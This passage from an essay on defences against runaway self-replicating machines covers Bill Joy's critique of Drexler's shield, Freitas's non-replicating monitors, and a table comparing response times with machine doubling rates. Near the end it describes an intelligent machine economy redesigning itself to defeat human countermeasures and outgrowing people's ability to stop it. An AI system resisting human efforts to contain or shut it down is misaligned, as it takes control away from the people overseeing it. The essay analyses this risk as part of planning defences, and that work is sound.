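Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in a 2000 article in *Wired* that Drexler's shield could develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect. He later said that a shield seemed "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it" (quoted in Freitas 2006, *Molecular Manufacturing*).

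Freitas replied that a ban on the research would not stop everyone, and would mostly delay the responsible groups who might build defences. Freitas and Merkle compare the defences they want to a fire service equipped for anything from a kitchen fire to a forest fire. They also quote Joy as saying in 2003 that people should "give the good guys a head start". This is a reasonable argument for studying shields, but it doesn't show that a shield would be safe to switch on.

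Freitas's choice of defenders that can't copy themselves answers Joy better, because a faulty one could damage only what was within its reach. Wrongly destroying one cell in every trillion that his monitors checked would do little harm to living things. A mistake that every monitor made at once would be much worse. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software that crashed about 8.5 million computers. If the monitors all misidentified wheat as goo, they could do comparable damage to farms.

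Defenders that copied themselves would be even more dangerous. They could make up for a late start, so people facing defeat would be tempted to use them. If they could also live on raw materials, they might replace the goo instead of just removing it. In Chen and colleagues' model, predatory probes that could mine replaced their prey in this way.

### Design against design

Designers can skip the small steps that evolution has to take, test an enemy on captured machines, and release a million copies on the first day. Starting with a stockpile lets the enemies catch up sooner, even if it doesn't change how fast they copy themselves. If enemies doubled twice as often as the machines, reducing the machines' initial advantage in mass from a million to one to a thousand to one would cut the time to catch up from 20 machine doublings to 10.

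But the design is often the quick part. Researchers in China published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020, and Moderna had settled on a vaccine design two days later. Britain gave the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine on 2 December. Testing and manufacturing took most of the time in between. The table shows how many times machines could have doubled in the time that several responses took.

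| Response | Time taken | At one doubling a year | At one a week | At one per 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET production to the report of a bacterium that eats it | 65 years | 65 | 3,400 | 2 million |
| Release of the moth to destruction of most prickly pear | 7 years | 7 | 365 | 220,000 |
| COVID-19 genome to first authorised vaccine | 11 months | 0.9 | 47 | 28,000 |
| One sweep of Freitas's net, if already in place | 1 day | 0.003 | 0.14 | 86 |

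If the machine economy doubled every year, people could plausibly design an enemy for it while it was still small. If it doubled every week, even a response as fast as the COVID-19 vaccine would arrive far too late unless people had prepared much of it beforehand. If it grew unconstrained and doubled every 1,000 seconds, only defences already in place would help.

An intelligent machine economy could use the same methods to protect itself. In the predator equations, the predators died out when the prey cut their catch rate more than fiftyfold. In a natural population, mutants with such a defence would first have to appear, and their descendants would then have to replace the rest of the population. A machine economy could design new armour after the first attack, send the plans to every factory that day and start refitting existing machines.

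Parasites and predators that arose by accident would be at a disadvantage, because they would have to adapt by trial and error to an opponent that could take them apart and study them. People or a rival machine economy could also study their opponent, and would have the best chance early on, before it had more factories than they did.
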